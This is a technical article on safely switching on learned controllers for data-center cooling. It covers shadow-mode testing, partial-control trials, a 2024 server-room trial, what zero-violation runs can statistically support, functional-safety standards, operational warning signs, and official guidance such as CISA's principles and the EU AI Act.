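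Someone could also falsify readings on purpose. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, models or software to bypass safety measures. The guards can't distinguish tampering from an ordinary sensor fault, but they don't need to because the safe response is the same. However, an attacker may alter several readings so that they agree with each other. An independent sensor with its own wiring, and equipment protection that the network can't reprogram, are therefore more useful than another plausibility check on the same data. Access control, auditing and encryption are still necessary.

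### Running without acting

Shadow mode is an easy way to find missing readings, wrong units, slow computers and limits that block everything. Many of these faults recur from site to site. After sorting out the data problems at their first building, Luo and colleagues turned them into a checklist, which made the work at the second building much quicker.

Shadow mode can't show what the logged commands would have done. Suppose the conventional controller holds the example room at 24 °C with a setpoint of 22 °C, while the learned controller keeps requesting a setpoint of 24 °C. The higher setpoint would have warmed the room to 26 °C. The log shows that the room was safe at 24 °C, but not whether it would have been safe at 26 °C or during a load jump from there.

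The model's forecasts are easier to check. Engineers can use it to predict the next reading from the command that the plant actually received, then compare the two. Any mismatch is a real error, but accurate forecasts are reassuring only for the commands that the conventional controller normally sends.

The length of this stage should depend on how often the important disturbances occur. For a 95% chance of including at least one random event, the run has to be about three times as long as the average interval between events, so an event that happens about once a month needs a three-month run. This is impractical for a heat wave that comes every few years, so simulation and fault tests have to cover it.

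### Controlling part of the plant

Putting only some units under learned control limits the harm from a mistake but makes it harder to detect. If the air from eleven identical cooling units mixes fully, and four of them deliver air that is 2 °C too warm, the average supply temperature rises by only 0.7 °C. With six such units it rises by 1.1 °C, and with all eleven by 2 °C. The conventionally controlled units may also work harder to compensate. Engineers should therefore watch the sensors closest to the learned units and check whether the other units are working harder.

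A mixture of controllers can also perform worse than either one alone. In one of Naug and colleagues' simulations, a learned controller ran only the cooling towers while conventional rules cooled the servers. Tower power fell from 237 to 208 kW, but the share of time that server temperatures stayed in range fell from 76.9% to 44.6%. When the same training method controlled the whole system, that share reached up to 84.3%. With a different training method, the mixture kept the servers in range slightly more often than conventional control did, but the towers used more power. A stage in which the learned controller runs only part of the plant therefore needs its own simulation before anyone tries it on a real plant.

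### The Chinese data center trial

The best public record of a staged switch-on comes from two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website. Zhan and colleagues ran their experiments there between January and December 2024. Each room had 10 or 11 cooling units, and the average server loads were around 550 and 610 kW. The learned controller sent fan and valve commands directly to the units.

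The team trained the controller without a simulator or exploration, using 20 months of records from one room and 15 months from the other, all produced by conventional control. Because these data were narrow, they built into the model knowledge of which units affect which sensors, and they penalized commands far from the recorded ones during training. Before sending any commands to the plant, they compared candidate policies on recorded data and inspected the policies' outputs.

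The data center's operator at first allowed them to control only four units per room. These stood in pairs on opposite sides of the room and mainly affected two cold aisles and the hot aisle between them. After good results, the team moved on to six units and finally to all of them:

| Units under learned control | Saving, room A | Saving, room B | Hours compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 to 18% | 14% | 21.5 in each room |
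| 6 | 16% | 16% | 143.5 in each room |
| All | 21% | 20% | 24 in A, 55 in B |

The savings are reductions in the energy the cooling units used per unit of server energy. They exclude the chillers and cooling towers. When the controller had full control of room A, this ratio fell from 4.32% to 3.40%, so the 21% saving amounts to less than 1% of the servers' electricity.

Most of the energy saving came from slower fans. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan running 10% slower needs 27% less power. The controller opened the water valves slightly more to compensate, which could have offset some of the saving by making the chillers use more power. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the chilled water pumps' speed or the water temperature when the learned controller took over, but they don't report the chillers' power use.

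Seasonal differences also weaken the comparison. The conventional figures come from two days in early May, while the runs with six units were in September and those with full control were in October and November. Two consecutive 14-day runs in room B are more convincing. The learned controller ran four units from June 17 to July 1, and PID control ran them from July 2 to 16. The learned controller used less cooling energy at every level of server load and kept the hot aisle near 30 °C, while under PID control the temperature clustered around 29 and 31.5 °C.

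The learned controller ran for a total of more than 2,000 hours without breaking a safety or operating limit. The cold aisles stayed well below their limit of 25 °C, and in one 48-hour comparison they were slightly cooler than under PID control. The saving didn't come from letting the room get warmer, so it is more credible as a gain in efficiency. But the trial is weak evidence about guards. The paper's description of the installed system includes filtering of bad readings and an average of the last five outputs, but no look-ahead check or automatic exit. Even if the system had those guards, the trial wouldn't have tested them, because the room stayed far from its limit.

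### Seven controllers on a testbed

The operator of a working data center won't let researchers try controllers that might overheat it, so the team built a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the cold aisle limit to 22 °C to make the task harder and compared seven controllers at three server loads, for six hours each. The controllers included PID control, the predictive method from Google's server floor and several other learned controllers.

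Two of the learned controllers, CCA and CQL, used little energy but broke the temperature limit. Zhan and colleagues' controller never broke it, and they report that it was also the most efficient at all three loads. Like their controller, CQL learns from fixed records, so offline training alone doesn't make a controller safe, and a site can't assume that the trial's results would hold for a different algorithm.

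The team also varied the reward's penalty for high temperatures. Multiplying it by 5 or 10 changed energy use by less than 5%, in no consistent direction, and all the versions stayed within the limit. This is encouraging for anyone choosing a penalty, but each version ran for only six hours at each of two loads.

### What zero violations can support

A trial without violations doesn't show that violations are impossible. Suppose they occur independently and at a constant rate r per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−rT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

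r = −ln(0.05) ÷ T = 3.0 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0015 per hour.

Running for 2,000 hours without a violation can't rule out a rate of one violation per 667 hours, or about 13 a year, though the true rate may be far lower.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because much of the trial covered only some of the units. The full-control runs in the savings table total 79 hours and include no summer weather. Alone, they give an upper bound on the violation rate of one per 26 hours, or about 330 a year.

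Functional safety standards ask for much lower rates. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protective function that works continuously or often, it sets these ranges:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free time needed to support the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
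| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The trial's upper bound is 150 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. This comparison is harsh, because a cold aisle at 25.1 °C is not a dangerous failure, and the standard applies to protective functions, not to programs that save energy. Engineers prove SIL 3 by combining known component failure rates with redundancy and a strict development process, rather than by waiting 3,400 years. This method works for a simple cutout switch but is hard to apply to a neural network.

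Any function that prevents injury or serious damage should be kept out of the learned controller. IEC 61511, a safety standard for process plants, similarly limits reliance on conventional control systems. Designers may not assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours unless they build it to the standard.

Counting violations also wastes most of the data. Two rooms with a 25 °C limit may both have no violations, though one peaks at 23.5 °C each day and the other at 24.9 °C. A site should record the smallest margin in every hour, along with the load and weather. If the margin shrinks each time the load rises, engineers can see the first breach coming.

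### Warning signs

After switch-on, a few measurements reveal most problems: the smallest margin, the share of commands at a limit, the number of interventions, the number of switches to the fallback controller and the forecast error.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Commands rest on a limit | The limit is too tight, the model underestimates a risk, or a sensor has drifted | Whether the old controller also ran there, and whether an independent sensor agrees |
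| Interventions become more frequent | Equipment has aged, the season has changed, or the latest retraining went wrong | Forecast errors before and after the last change |
| Interventions suddenly stop | The guard has crashed, or someone has bypassed it | A harmless test command that the guard should refuse |
| Control keeps switching between the learned controller and the fallback | The return rule is too lenient, or the cause of the first exit remains | The reason for each exit |
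| Savings vanish when limits tighten | The savings came from a thinner margin | Energy use at equal temperature and load |
| Forecast errors grow in one direction | A sensor has drifted, a coil is dirty, or a valve is stuck | Maintenance records and a calibrated thermometer |
| Operators override the controller more often | They have noticed a problem that the limits don't cover | The operators' own explanation |

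The number of guard interventions varies by chance from week to week. If a guard averages ten interventions a week and they are independent, a week with 14 or more happens about once in seven weeks. A week with 20 or more happens about once in 290 weeks, so it deserves an investigation. Interventions tend to come in clusters, so a site should set its threshold for investigating from its own records.

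The source of the savings is worth testing. In the example room, engineers could lower the warmest permitted setpoint from 24 to 23.5 °C for a few weeks. If most of the savings remain, the controller is probably coordinating the equipment better. If they disappear, they came from running with less safety margin, and the owner should decide whether that trade is worthwhile.

CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes or unnecessary downtime. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, so planned days under conventional control give them useful practice and also test the fallback controller.

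### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

No learned controller is known to have caused a cooling or power failure in a data center in 2025 or 2026, including the failures in Portsmouth and the Netherlands. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few plants use learned controllers and public accounts of outages seldom mention which program chose the setpoints.

The background rate of failures is rising. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports the increase using data from the Energy Incident Register. The total can't show whether learned controllers contributed. To find out, investigators would need records of what was controlling the plant, the last commands it sent and whether any guard intervened. A site that keeps these logs can at least answer the question for its own failures.

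### Official guidance and standards

The most directly relevant official document is the CISA guidance. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on December 3, 2025: three from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice to owners of critical infrastructure and not a binding rule. Its subject is operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment, and it sets out four principles:

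- Understand the risks of AI, and train staff in them.
- Check that there is a business case for using AI in the plant, and manage the risks from data and vendors.
- Set up governance, and keep testing the models.
- Build in oversight and failsafes, and include AI in incident response plans.

Its list of risks matches many of the failures found in building trials, including poor sensor data, models that become less accurate as the plant changes, and decisions that engineers can't explain afterward. It also notes that regulators may require an audit trail of AI decisions, which is another reason to log each request alongside the command the guard sent. Most of its examples, however, involve AI that detects faults or advises operators. A program that changes chiller setpoints by itself every five minutes has more control over the plant, so an owner should treat the guidance as a minimum.

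ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, in January 2024. It describes ways to use AI inside or alongside safety functions, but a technical report contains no requirements, so a vendor can't certify a product against it. NERC, the North American grid reliability body, has binding standards for critical infrastructure protection, but they cover the cybersecurity of systems that run the bulk power grid and don't normally apply to data center cooling.

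The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of electricity, heating, gas or water. These obligations were originally set to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this category, so an owner has to check which date applies. The design of the guards may affect the classification. An owner has a good argument that a learned controller is not a safety component if it only saves energy and sits behind conventional guards, but a much weaker one if a learned model decides whether a command is safe.
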